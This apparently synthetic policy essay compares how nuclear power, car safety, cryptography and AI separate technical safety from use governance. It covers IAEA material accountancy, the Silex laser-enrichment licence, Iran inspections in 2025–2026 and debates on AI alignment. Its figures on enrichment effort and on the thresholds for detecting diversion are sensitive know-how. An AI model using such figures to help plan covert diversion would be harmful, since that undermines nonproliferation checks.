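# Separating technical safety from use governance in nuclear power, cars, cryptography and AI

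## What technical safety and use governance are

Technical safety and use governance are two tasks in preventing a technology from doing harm, and success at one does not ensure success at the other. A nuclear reactor can run for decades without an accident while producing plutonium that a government can use in a bomb. A sound cipher protects criminals' messages as well as banks' payments. In both cases the engineers have done their job, and the remaining danger comes from how people use the result.

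Technical safety here means work on the technology itself, so that it functions as intended and does not harm anyone by failing. It includes cooling systems, brakes and the mathematical analysis that finds weak points in a cipher. Use governance means the rules and institutions that decide who may use a technology and for what. Examples include driving licences, speed limits and export permits. Use governance is most clearly needed for dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses or, more loosely, both harmless and harmful ones.

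In the nuclear field, use governance includes nonproliferation and nuclear security. The policy analyst Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, uses "nonproliferation" for the goal of keeping states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, and "nuclear security" for keeping unauthorized people away from civilian nuclear material and plants. He treats nuclear safety, which means preventing unintended radiation releases, separately because the consequences of failure and the ways to reduce the risk are different. He adds that neither nonproliferation nor nuclear security has a universally accepted definition.

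The line between technical safety and use governance is not always clear. Some limits on use are built into the artifact, such as a device that holds a lorry below a set speed, or an AI model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests. Engineers build these limits, but the limits enforce a decision about use. Safety engineers also need to know how people will use what they build. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a handbook chapter that draws on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, argues that design choices in the model or algorithm cannot make an AI system safe by themselves, and that engineers have to analyse hazards in the context of use. That seems right, and it also applies to brakes, whose designer has to know how fast people drive and on what roads. Learning how people will use something is still a separate task from deciding which uses to allow.

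Technical safety also involves value judgements. According to a blog post from the Edinburgh Futures Institute, women die at higher rates in car crashes because experts designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average male body. Choosing whose body to protect was a value judgement about how the car performs in a crash, and it did not affect who may drive or where.

### Uranium, plutonium, keys and weights

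Natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel of a few percent, while a practical warhead, according to Acton, needs at least 80 percent. About one atom in 143 is uranium-235 in natural uranium, compared with one in 25 in fuel enriched to 4 percent. Leaving aside losses in the waste, a plant that makes this fuel has already removed more than four-fifths of the uranium-238 atoms that a bomb-maker would have to remove.

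Plutonium is another material that can be used to make a bomb. In a running reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium within days. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel until someone separates it chemically, which is called reprocessing. Experts have argued over whether plutonium from ordinary power reactors is suitable for a weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats almost all plutonium as usable in one. The agency considers a bomb possible with roughly eight kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. Acton notes that critics think a first bomb could need less.

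A cipher is a procedure for scrambling a message, and the key is the secret number that controls the scrambling. Even someone who knows the procedure can't easily recover the message without the key. Each binary digit added to the key doubles the number of keys an attacker must try but hardly increases the legitimate user's work. A key of 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion per second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. This calculation is the same regardless of who the user is or what the message is for.

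The AI model behind a modern chatbot is a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, which people can copy as a file. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous body of writing. In post-training, the developer adjusts them further to change how the model behaves, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. People can then use the same weights for poetry, accountancy and chemistry. Earlier technologies could rarely be used for such different tasks without modification.

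### Four forms of separation

Institutional separation means assigning technical safety and use governance to different laws, agencies, professions or regulated parties. A legislature separates them by law when one statute covers how manufacturers build cars and another covers how people drive them. Separation by agency gives the tasks to different offices, as when a national regulator licenses a reactor as safe and IAEA inspectors check that no material has gone to weapons. The inspectors use a method that has little to do with reactor safety. They compare the quantity of uranium or plutonium that should be at a site with the quantity they find. Because they can only sample and measure imperfectly, they can reach statistical confidence but not certainty. They cannot physically stop a government from diverting material, but they can threaten to expose it early.

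Separation by profession comes more from training and habit than from statute. Mathematicians look for flaws in ciphers, for example, and licensing officials decide which foreign customers may buy them. This form of separation is easy to overlook because nobody has to enact it. Its particular risk is that one profession leaves a question to another that is not working on it. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of research on giving AI systems human values, reports that the field leans towards the technical side. The review accepts that separating technical questions from value questions is a convenient way to narrow a research paper, but argues that this hides how the two interact.

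Separation by regulated party divides rules by who must obey them. With cars, the manufacturer is responsible for the brakes and the driver for the speed. In AI, the corresponding choice is between rules for models, which bind developers, and rules for uses, which bind whoever uses a model. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* reports that some people think developers can prevent certain harms most efficiently while building the model, while critics reply that constraints on models hamper useful applications and prevent little harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that the burden of a rule stays with the party it regulates. Rules on uses raise costs for a developer's customers, some of whom then stop using the product, so the developer loses revenue too. They propose regulating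 large AI companies as companies, with annual research spending as one possible trigger. The rules would cover matters that are not properties of any model, such as how a company protects its algorithmic secrets. Such a law would partly undo the separation by regulated party, though they do not want it to be the only kind of AI law.

The four forms need not coincide. One agency can administer two statutes, and two agencies can regulate the same company.

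Separating technical safety from use governance is different from separating an industry's regulator from its promoter. An agency that both subsidizes and licenses reactors has a conflict of interest, which a government can remove by splitting the agency in two. The new regulator may then be responsible for both technical safety and use governance, or for only one of them. A country can therefore have a fully independent regulator without assigning technical safety and use governance to separate institutions, and the reverse is also possible.

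### The division-of-labour claim about AI

The comparison with reactors, cars and ciphers is relevant to a claim about how to divide the work on AI. The claim is that AI researchers can work on making systems do what their operators intend, which is called technical alignment, and leave others to decide which uses to permit. This resembles what the philosopher Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, called the "simple thesis": that researchers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values people choose later. The claims differ because Gabriel's question is which values to build into a system. A developer could answer "obedience to the operator" and still not have decided who may operate the system or for what purposes.

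The computer scientist Boaz Barak gives roughly that answer in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025). He would count technical alignment as solved if AI systems followed both the words and the intent of their instructions, and if people could get from them an accurate account of their reasoning and actions. Such systems would not need to love humanity, and they could still carry out harmful instructions. Barak still lists arms races, state surveillance and social upheaval as dangers after alignment is solved, and he assigns the work on them to industry, academia and government together. He thinks the world could cope with some badly used AI if most computing power ran systems obedient to responsible actors and people strengthened defences against attack. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) says that technical alignment assumes a system is safe if it does as it is told. Barak does not assume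 this, but he does assume that the technical problem has a solution, a premise he states and declines to defend. He models the solution on cryptography, where a longer key cuts an attacker's chances exponentially, and he concedes that nobody yet knows whether reliability in AI improves with effort at anything like that rate.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, the philosopher LaCroix (2026) disputes that engineers can solve alignment in this way. He starts from the economic account of delegation, in which a principal gives a task to an agent, and problems arise when their objectives differ or when one knows something the other does not. AI has many principals: developers, users, regulators, and people who never chose to deal with the system. A system may be transparent and perform almost perfectly, yet still serve one group to the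 detriment of another. His example is predictive policing. Software that learns from past arrests takes on the biases in those records, and the communities it affects most have the least power to correct it. For LaCroix, the question is therefore whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, and only continuing institutions can settle that. He expects this to become harder as models become more general and reach more people.

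Barak and LaCroix disagree partly because they define "alignment" differently. Barak means obedience to an operator, while LaCroix includes everyone the system affects. LaCroix also says that his sources of misalignment can be separated in analysis, though they are not independent in practice, and that he wants to complement technical work, not replace it. A defender of the division of labour could accept all of that. But LaCroix's argument does make the phrase "functions as intended" harder to defend, because it leaves open whose intention counts. Carmakers, drivers and pedestrians all want brakes to stop the car, so the question doesn't arise there, but it does for predictive policing, where the people involved may want different things from the system.

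In his essay, Barak worries that governments will get "overly obedient" AI systems, which would never leak evidence of secret surveillance as Edward Snowden did. The better engineers get at making AI obedient, the worse this problem of use becomes. He suggests, among other remedies, requiring government AI to obey the constitution and other laws before anything else. This is sensible, but it puts a rule about use inside the system, and engineers then have to build it.

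Gabriel has a more technical reason to doubt that the choice of values can be left until after the technical work. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, much as utilitarianism holds that people should maximize total happiness. This method fits less well with rights, which forbid certain acts however large the total gain. The way a system is built may therefore favour some values before anyone has chosen them. Newer methods weaken the example somewhat. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes "constitutional AI", in which developers supply a list of principles in ordinary language, and classes it as a way of implementing norms, not of choosing them. Developers can presumably rewrite such a list more easily than they can redesign a reward. Experiments would be needed to show whether a model follows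 every possible list equally well. Gabriel himself thought openness to many values was a good aim, but one that designers would have to pursue deliberately.

The legal scholar Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, would divide the labour differently. He says alignment needs both a technical and a normative solution, and that existing law can supply much of the normative one. An AI assistant aligned to the law and asked to book a hotel room would refuse to blackmail the hotelier for a cheaper rate, even if its user had no objection. Legislatures and courts would still write the rules, but researchers could hardly leave permitted uses to others, since they would have to make the system understand and apply those rules.

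### Three tests

This report compares the four technologies using three tests of its own. One is whether technical safety and use governance each met their goals. Technical safety meets its goal if the technology stops harming people through failure, and use governance does if forbidden uses stay rare. These results need separate evidence, because a low accident rate at reactors does not show that nuclear weapons have not spread.

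Another question is whether harms fell between the two sides. Acton describes how this can happen even when both sides have an institution. In 2009 GE Hitachi asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to license a plant that would enrich uranium with lasers. The company advertised the plant as smaller than a centrifuge plant and said it would use less energy, which raised the question of whether a secret copy would be harder to find. The commission held that its only role in nonproliferation was to oversee how the company handled classified information, and that the rest was the executive branch's responsibility. The executive branch ignored the issue. By the time the commission granted the licence in September 2012, the only body with detailed knowledge of the process that had tried to analyse the proliferation risk was the company itself. Its analysis was reportedly seven pages long, including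 three pages of its authors' biographies. Acton's complaint is that no public body tried to weigh the plant's benefits against its drawbacks. He finds that balance hard to judge and does not claim that the licence was a mistake.

The remaining test is whether measures on one side damaged the other. A government that wants to read criminals' messages may require short cipher keys, which also let thieves read a bank's messages. Technical safety measures can also damage use governance, as in Barak's worry about governments with perfectly obedient machines.

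A good result on all three would still not prove that separation was the cause. Acton counted only fifteen states that ran enrichment or reprocessing plants. A technology with so few holders has chokepoints, where a handful of suppliers can stop a use no matter how a government arranges its agencies.

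## How reactor safety and nonproliferation became separate systems

The United States began with one commission for everything nuclear. Reactor safety and nonproliferation gradually separated over the next thirty years, as Congress and other governments dealt with different problems. Acton points out that the technology was military first. The Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, ran the first reactor, separated plutonium and enriched uranium before anyone used these methods for peaceful purposes. The government therefore controlled who could have the technology before there was a civilian industry to regulate for safety.

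### From one commission to two

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that took over the bomb programme. The Act made nuclear material a government monopoly and kept the technology from foreigners, including allies, a strategy that Acton calls "develop and deny". There was little to separate under this arrangement, because the commission owned the reactors and so supervised only itself and its contractors on safety, and nonproliferation largely meant secrecy. American planners considered international inspection that year and rejected it. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, which informed the first US proposal for controlling atomic energy, concluded that a ban on atomic weapons could not rely on inspectors, and favoured international control of nuclear fuel production.

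President Eisenhower changed course in 1953 and offered, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech, to share nuclear materials and technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 then allowed commercial nuclear power and exports. This created the risk that an American utility might run a reactor unsafely near a town, and the separate risk that a foreign government might take plutonium for weapons from a reactor it ran safely. The Atomic Energy Commission regulated the utilities through safety rules and licences. The United States attached conditions to its sales to foreign governments, such as a promise of peaceful use and some form of monitoring.

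The commission also had to promote nuclear power, and it still made weapons. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*, the earlier commission's regulators tried to protect the public without imposing requirements heavy enough to hold back the industry's growth. Critics called this a conflict of interest. On 11 October 1974 President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which split the agency in two. Both successor agencies opened on 19 January 1975, according to their official historians, Wellock and Boyle (2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over civilian regulation. Research and weapons went to an energy agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

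When Congress separated the regulator from the promoter, it left the NRC with duties in both safety and nonproliferation. When the NRC licenses a plant, it mainly examines safety, but it also sets conditions for guarding and accounting for nuclear material. It also checks how companies protect classified designs and, with the Department of Energy, runs the system that tracks nuclear material in the United States.

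The NRC also licenses some nuclear exports. Before an American company can sell a reactor abroad, the State Department must negotiate an agreement with the buyer's government, and US officials must assess how the agreement would affect nonproliferation. The company then needs an NRC licence for each export of a reactor, certain key components or fuel. It also needs permission from the Department of Commerce to export equipment outside the reactor's core, and from the Department of Energy to share technical knowledge. The safety regulator therefore makes some decisions about foreign use, but other parts of government make most nonproliferation policy.

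### Binding safeguards and advisory safety standards

The IAEA also has both tasks, but its powers over them differ greatly. Governments agreed on its statute in 1956. Eisenhower had imagined that the agency would collect surplus bomb material and distribute it for peaceful work, but this never happened. Instead, the agency began inspecting particular reactors and materials when both governments in a nuclear sale asked it to. These inspections and the accounting behind them are called safeguards.

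The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 greatly expanded safeguards by requiring member states without nuclear weapons to accept them on all their nuclear activities. The standard safeguards agreement does not limit what those activities may be, so a state may enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel as long as it declares the material and lets inspectors check it. The treaty lets five nuclear-armed states accept only the inspections they volunteer for. When Acton wrote in 2016, inspectors were applying safeguards at one American facility, a storage vault.

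Safety standards, by contrast, bind states only in projects that the IAEA assists, unless a government writes them into its own law. They also bind the agency in its own operations. The IAEA's *Safety, Security and Safeguards from a Regulatory Perspective* (2023), written by a forum of national regulators, describes them as standards that member states "adopt and use". The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety is a binding treaty, but it relies on governments to review one another's reports and gives inspectors no right of entry.

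Acton asks why nuclear security also lacks a comprehensive binding treaty, although most governments would agree that keeping bomb material from terrorists is good for everyone. Part of his answer is that the Cold War superpowers feared the spread of nuclear weapons and pressed their allies to renounce them, but neither would have welcomed foreigners supervising its own plants. The same reluctance probably helps explain why safety standards stayed advisory. The IAEA's "firewall" between its safeguards and security work can be awkward in practice, because an inspector who notices poor protection against theft during a safeguards visit may not officially report it.

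### Material accountancy

Safeguards rest mainly on a form of bookkeeping called material accountancy. It works because the mass of each uranium or plutonium isotope changes only in a nuclear reactor, so whatever enters any other plant must either leave it or still be there.

The operator first divides a site into zones, called material balance areas. France had 182 of them on 45 sites in 2020, according to Vial (2021), in *The French Touch of the 3S Concept*. For each zone the operator records every receipt and shipment, and at intervals measures everything on hand. The balance for the period is:

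MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". A store that starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg should hold 110 kg. If the operator finds 109.5 kg, the MUF is 0.5 kg.

Inspectors then check the operator's figures by comparing the plant's records with the government's reports to the IAEA and measuring a sample of the material themselves. Between visits, they rely on seals and cameras. If a seal is intact, inspectors can be fairly confident that the container still holds what they measured last time.

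MUF can be above zero even if no one has taken anything, because scales and chemical analyses have errors and some plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes or leaves with the waste. These causes are hard to tell apart from diversion when the amount that matters is small. The IAEA's benchmark is a "significant quantity", the bomb-sized amount of 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235.

If a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its operator can measure the yearly balance to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Even if no plutonium is missing, the operator cannot prove it from the accounts alone.

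Diversion is harder to detect if the 1 percent is a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Measurement error alone would then produce a MUF above about 132 kg in one year out of twenty, so inspectors who accept false alarms at that rate in years without a diversion would have to ignore any smaller MUF. For them to catch a diversion nineteen times out of twenty, it would have to be about 263 kg, or nearly 33 significant quantities.

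Inspectors can detect smaller losses if the operator takes stock more often. In one month the same plant handles 667 kg, so a 1 percent error is under 7 kg, and inspectors could reliably detect a loss of about 22 kg. But an instrument at the outlet that always reads 1 percent too high could hide a loss of 80 kg over a year, however often the operator takes stock. Inspectors at such plants therefore also rely on cameras, seals and knowledge of the plant's design. Power reactors are easier to monitor because their fuel comes in large assemblies that inspectors can count.

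For decades the agency applied this method almost entirely to sites that governments had declared. The drafters of the standard safeguards agreement presumably thought that nobody could hide a plant making bomb material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had a secret weapons programme. In 1997 the IAEA's board endorsed an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and requires governments to report more of their activities. States can refuse to sign it. By 2014 it was in force in 118 of the 184 treaty members without nuclear weapons. The agency had concluded that 65 of those had no undeclared material. Acton thinks finding small hidden centrifuge plants is still almost certainly the inspectors' hardest technical problem.

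### India's 1974 test

On 18 May 1974, five months before Ford signed the Act that broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s and that used heavy water from the United States. India had promised both countries that it would use what they supplied for peaceful purposes. No IAEA inspector checked the reactor, and India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

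India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied that it had broken its word. The label had some basis at the time, since the United States had its own programme to study nuclear explosions for digging canals and releasing natural gas. But the same kind of device could also destroy a city. The original supply agreements did not expressly rule out such explosions, but both suppliers had objected to them in writing before the test. The United States told India in 1970 that it would not consider the use of CIRUS plutonium in "peaceful" explosives a peaceful use, and Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, sent a similar warning in 1971. Reactor safety had no bearing on this, because CIRUS could make plutonium for a bomb while operating normally. Use governance failed because the suppliers had accepted a vague promise at the outset and had no independent way to check it.

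The suppliers then tightened their terms. Several of them formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export rules. The group later required most buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, although the United States persuaded it to exempt India. In 1976 the NRC delayed licences for fuel exports to an American-supplied reactor in India. Acton cites this delay as evidence that the commission once took a broader view of its nonproliferation role than it does now.

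### The Silex licence

By the time GE Hitachi applied to build its laser-enrichment plant in 2009, the NRC had a much narrower view of its role. Apart from protecting secrets, it left proliferation to the executive branch. The enrichment process was called Silex, after the Australian firm that invented it. Acton explains that when Australia transferred the process to the United States, the government assessed the transfer but did not consider what would happen if a company made laser enrichment a commercial success.

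The American Physical Society, the physicists' professional body, had tried to close this gap in November 2010 by petitioning the NRC to require a proliferation assessment from anyone applying to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. It worried that smaller, more efficient enrichment methods would help weapons spread, according to Physics World's *US physicists call for change in nuclear licensing*. The commission issued the Silex licence in September 2012, before it had decided on the petition. A month later its staff recommended rejecting the petition, and the commissioners agreed on 22 May 2013, according to *Addressing Proliferation Concerns within the Existing NRC Regulatory Framework*.

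The commission gave two main reasons in its blog post *Assessing NRC's Nonproliferation Efforts* (2013), which Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire reprinted. It said that its rules already took nonproliferation into account, and that the federal government can judge the risk better than a company applying for a licence because it has diplomats and intelligence agencies.

The second reason has some force. A company that wants a licence has little incentive to describe its product as a danger, and GE Hitachi's own brief assessment does not suggest that applicants would do the work well. But that is a reason to give the task to another part of government, and nobody did. The NRC may also have had the power to require such assessments. The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, had concluded in March 2012 that the commission could reasonably read its duty to promote the "common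 defense and security" as authority to do so. The commissioners' one concession was to tell staff to review the rules periodically, so that the rules could meet new proliferation challenges from technologies the NRC had not licensed before (Bavol, 2013, *Staff Requirements*).

Nobody built the plant that the NRC licensed in 2012, but the technology is now closer to commercial use. Global Laser Enrichment, started by GE Hitachi and now owned by Silex Systems and the Canadian uranium company Cameco, submitted a new application for a site in Paducah, Kentucky. The NRC accepted it for review in August 2025 and issued the licence on 30 November 2026, two months ahead of schedule, according to WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* (2026). The company plans to start by re-enriching waste from an old government plant next door, but it has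 not yet made a final investment decision.

Fakti.bg's *US approves first laser uranium enrichment plant* gives the Paducah plant's licensed limits as 8 percent uranium-235 and six million separative work units a year, the industry's measure of enrichment effort. Making one significant quantity at 90 percent from natural uranium takes roughly 5,400 of these units. A secret plant with about a thousandth of Paducah's capacity could therefore make that amount in a year, if the laser process can reach 90 percent. In 2016, Acton listed whether it could as one of the questions that the government had not tried to answer.

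The environmental review of the Paducah plant was thorough by comparison. According to WKMS's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff recommend license for Global Laser Enrichment’s Paducah site* (2026), the final statement was more than 200 pages long and considered the plant's effects on the Indiana bat, the monarch butterfly and the cotton mouse. Federal law requires such a review. After the NRC rejected the physicists' petition, Acton found no comparable routine review for proliferation anywhere in the US government, and he knew of no other country that had one.

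### Separate experts or a joint approach

Nuclear specialists call the question of how closely these fields should work together "3S", for safety, security and safeguards. In *Interfaces among Safety, Security, and Safeguards (3S)*, Sanders, Pope and colleagues (2015) match safety to accidents, security to terrorists and saboteurs, and safeguards to governments that divert material.

France assigns nuclear safety, security and safeguards to separate bodies. When Vial, a French safeguards official, described the system in 2021, an independent authority handled safety and made more than 1,800 inspections a year. A department of the energy ministry handled security, with about 150 inspections. A small committee under the prime minister handled safeguards, but inspectors from the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear body, did the checking. Vial argues that the three follow different and even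 contradictory principles. Safety officials publish what they find to earn public confidence, while security officials keep their findings from possible attackers. Safeguards officials answer to France's international commitments.

I think the strongest reason to keep safeguards separate from safety and security is that safeguards police the government itself, rather than companies and criminals. No national agency, however expert its staff, can credibly certify that its own state is not building a bomb, so the final judgement has to come from outside.

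Separation also has a diplomatic advantage. In *Integrating Nuclear Security Dialogue into the Broader Non-Proliferation Regime*, Findlay (2024) considers whether nuclear security would benefit from joining the wider nonproliferation debate. He notes that security tends to be seen as a technical subject, and that IAEA members now adopt resolutions on it with relatively little controversy. Nonproliferation meetings are much more bitter, with disputes over disarmament and the Middle East. A merger might bring security more attention, but also draw it into those disputes.

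The case for joining the fields comes mostly from engineering. Safety and security staff try to keep people away from nuclear material, while safeguards inspectors need to reach it. A barrier that slows an intruder can also lengthen the escape route in a fire. Sanders and colleagues add that plant operators have little experience of safeguards and that designers have even less. Conflicts discovered only after construction are expensive to fix.

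Small modular reactors, which companies plan to build in factories and ship to their sites, make this more pressing. The regulators' forum warned that compact designs may leave areas too dangerous for inspectors to enter while the reactor runs. In some molten-salt reactors, radioactive material can plate onto surfaces inside the plant. Inspectors can't count fuel dissolved in a liquid the way they count solid assemblies, so designers have to provide places to measure it. The forum wants safeguards specialists on the design team from the start. Designing a reactor so that it can be inspected is separate from designing it so that its material is harder to use in weapons.

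These positions are closer than they look. France already connects safety with security by requiring safety inspectors to pass on findings that matter for security, and it connects security with safeguards by using one set of nuclear material accounts for both. Vial doubts only that safety and safeguards need a direct link, because operators already send design information to Euratom and the IAEA. The regulators' forum considers it neither realistic nor necessary to change the principles each field uses in its assessments. Vial's view suits a country with a large fleet of familiar reactors. The forum has the better argument for a molten-salt reactor that exists only as a design, since the same pipework determines whether the reactor is safe and whether anyone can measure its fuel.

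Neither arrangement would have dealt with the problem Silex raised, because safety and safeguards engineers could have worked together perfectly on the plant without anyone asking whether its commercial success would encourage other countries to copy it.

### Inspections in Iran since June 2025

Iran is a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and says it does not want a bomb. Until June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited its facilities almost every day. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that they could estimate its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent at 440.9 kg. That much uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. It was not yet enriched to the level that a practical warhead needs, but most of the enrichment work was already done. Other governments knew from safeguards how much of this uranium Iran had, but safeguards had not stopped Iran from producing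 it.

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites that month, the United States joined in, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. In November the IAEA (2025) reported that the inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that had not been attacked. A second war began in February 2026, and by November the Bushehr power plant was the only site still open to inspectors, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

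Inspectors cannot easily account for nuclear material after such a gap. They have a beginning inventory from June 2025, but no ending inventory and no reliable record of what anyone has moved since. They do not know where the 440.9 kg is, or where another 8,599.6 kg of uranium at lower enrichment is. In a report of 13 November 2026, covered by The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote that the agency could not conclude that Iran had diverted nothing. That reflects missing information and is not evidence of diversion. Inspectors also still do not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They planned to visit it the next day, but the attacks began before they could.

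Acton compares safeguards to a burglar alarm, which is useful only if someone responds. In 2016 he thought the nonproliferation system had more trouble responding to violations than detecting them, and the record supports him. The IAEA's board found North Korea in violation in 1994, twelve years before its first nuclear test. The agency had enough evidence for such a finding on Iran by November 2003, but the board waited two years, partly because members feared that a finding would disrupt negotiations or help justify an American attack.

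Acton writes that only military force offers any possibility of physically preventing a state from using its nuclear material for weapons. In Iran, the strikes damaged the plants, but inspectors also lost their knowledge of the stockpile as a result. The strikes may also do longer-lasting harm to inspections. Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the strikes, and if other governments come to believe this, they will have a reason to show inspectors less.

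The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in twenty years. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran to readmit inspectors to the bombed sites and accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied that the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, 2026, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*).

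## How the 1966 US laws separated vehicle design from traffic law

Congress divided the work on car safety much faster than governments had done for nuclear power. On 9 September 1966 President Lyndon Johnson signed two laws. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act required federal safety standards for new vehicles, and the Highway Safety Act supported state programmes for drivers and roads. By then the states had been licensing drivers, setting speed limits and policing the roads for decades. Time magazine noted that year that the federal government had safety standards for every major form of transport except the car. As with nuclear technology, use governance came before regulation of the machine itself.

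### Blaming the driver

For most of the century, American road safety efforts focused on roads and drivers. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) describes how carmakers supported better roads and more skilled drivers while making cars bigger, faster and more powerful. In 1956, Ford advertised a car with extra safety features, but it sold badly, and the industry decided that safety did not help sales.

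When Congress took up car safety in 1966, the big carmakers at first blamed driver error and poor roads, according to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress. They could point to an estimate by the National Safety Council, a private safety organisation, that careless driving caused 85 percent of accidents. That estimate may have been about right, since police listed half of all fatally injured drivers as having been drinking. But even when a driver's mistake caused a crash, the people inside might have survived in a car with a different design.

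A few researchers had been studying why people die in crashes. In 1942 Hugh De Haven, who had survived a plane crash as a young man, published a study of people who had lived through falls of 50 to 150 feet. They survived largely because what they landed on gave way a little, making the stop less sudden. De Haven later started a crash-injury research programme at Cornell University. By the 1960s engineers were distinguishing the car's own collision from a "second collision", in which the occupants hit the inside of the car. Time magazine reported that the steering wheel impaled a fifth of the people who died. Experiments also disproved the earlier view of many experts that occupants did best if the crash threw them clear of the car.

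Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, brought these ideas to the public. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), he accused the industry of designing dangerous cars and of financing safety groups that kept attention on drivers. He told a Senate subcommittee in February 1966 that even bad or drunk drivers should have a "second line of defense" in a car that protects them in a crash. General Motors, through a lawyer, had hired private detectives to find something discreditable about him. When this came out, the company's president apologised at a televised hearing, and the book became a bestseller.

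Time called the book "arresting, though one-sided", which seems fair. Nader's best-known example was the Chevrolet Corvair, which he said tended to go out of control and roll over. A 1972 federal study concluded that the early Corvairs were no worse in this respect than comparable cars of their time, but his argument for a second line of defence did not depend on the Corvair.

### The physics of a survivable crash

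If a person travelling at speed *v* slows down at a constant rate and stops over a distance *d*, the deceleration is:

a = v² / 2d

Stopping from 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) over 0.6 m means a deceleration of about 161 m/s², or 16 times gravity (16 g). Stopping over 0.1 m means about 98 g. For a 75 kg adult, the average force is about the weight of 1.2 tonnes in the first case and 7.4 tonnes in the second.

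A belted occupant stops over roughly the longer distance when the front of the car crumples, because the belt makes them slow down with the car. An unbelted occupant keeps moving at close to 50 km/h until something stops them, perhaps a dashboard that gives by a few centimetres. The formula gives only the average deceleration, and the peaks in a real crash are well above it. The injury also depends on where the force is applied, since a force that a belt spreads over the pelvis and ribs can be fatal if a steering column concentrates it on the chest.

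Traffic law mainly affects speed, *v*, and vehicle design mainly affects stopping distance, *d*. Speed has the larger effect because deceleration depends on its square. To keep deceleration at 16 g in a crash at 100 km/h, a designer would have to provide 2.4 m of stopping distance, which few cars have room for. Crashworthiness, meaning how well a vehicle protects its occupants in a crash, can therefore compensate for only so much speed. Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h cuts the deceleration by 36 percent in any car.

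William Haddon, the public-health physician whom Johnson chose to run both of the new programmes, turned this sort of reasoning into a general method. He treated energy as the cause of injury, much as a doctor treats a bacterium as the cause of an infection, and looked for every point at which someone could keep it from reaching the body. He arranged those points in a table that researchers now call the Haddon matrix. Here is an example for a drunk driver who leaves a country road at night and heads for a tree:

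| | Driver | Vehicle | Road and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | Police checks deter drinking before driving | Good brakes and headlights help the driver stay on the road | Reflective markings show the bend |
| During the crash | The driver is wearing a belt | The belt, air bag and crumpling front make the stop less sudden | A guardrail keeps the car away from the tree |
| After the crash | A healthy driver is more likely to survive the injuries | The fuel tank does not leak | An ambulance arrives quickly |

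The older approach focused on the driver before the crash. Haddon's table gave equal weight to the other eight boxes, and officials could choose whichever measure worked best without first deciding who was at fault. The seat belt appears in two columns because it must be both installed and worn.

### What the two laws required

The vehicle Act covered the middle column of Haddon's table. Johnson's original bill would have let the government decide whether to issue standards. Senator Abraham Ribicoff, who had led the hearings, wanted to require them, and Congress agreed. The Act required interim standards for domestic and imported vehicles by the end of January 1967, and revised ones a year later. It also made manufacturers notify buyers of safety defects. No member of Congress voted against the vehicle bill, and only three representatives opposed the highway bill.

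Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the standards, a much lighter requirement than the licence a reactor needs before it can run. The regulator can test cars after they go on sale and order a recall, which is reasonable because one faulty car endangers far fewer people than one faulty reactor.

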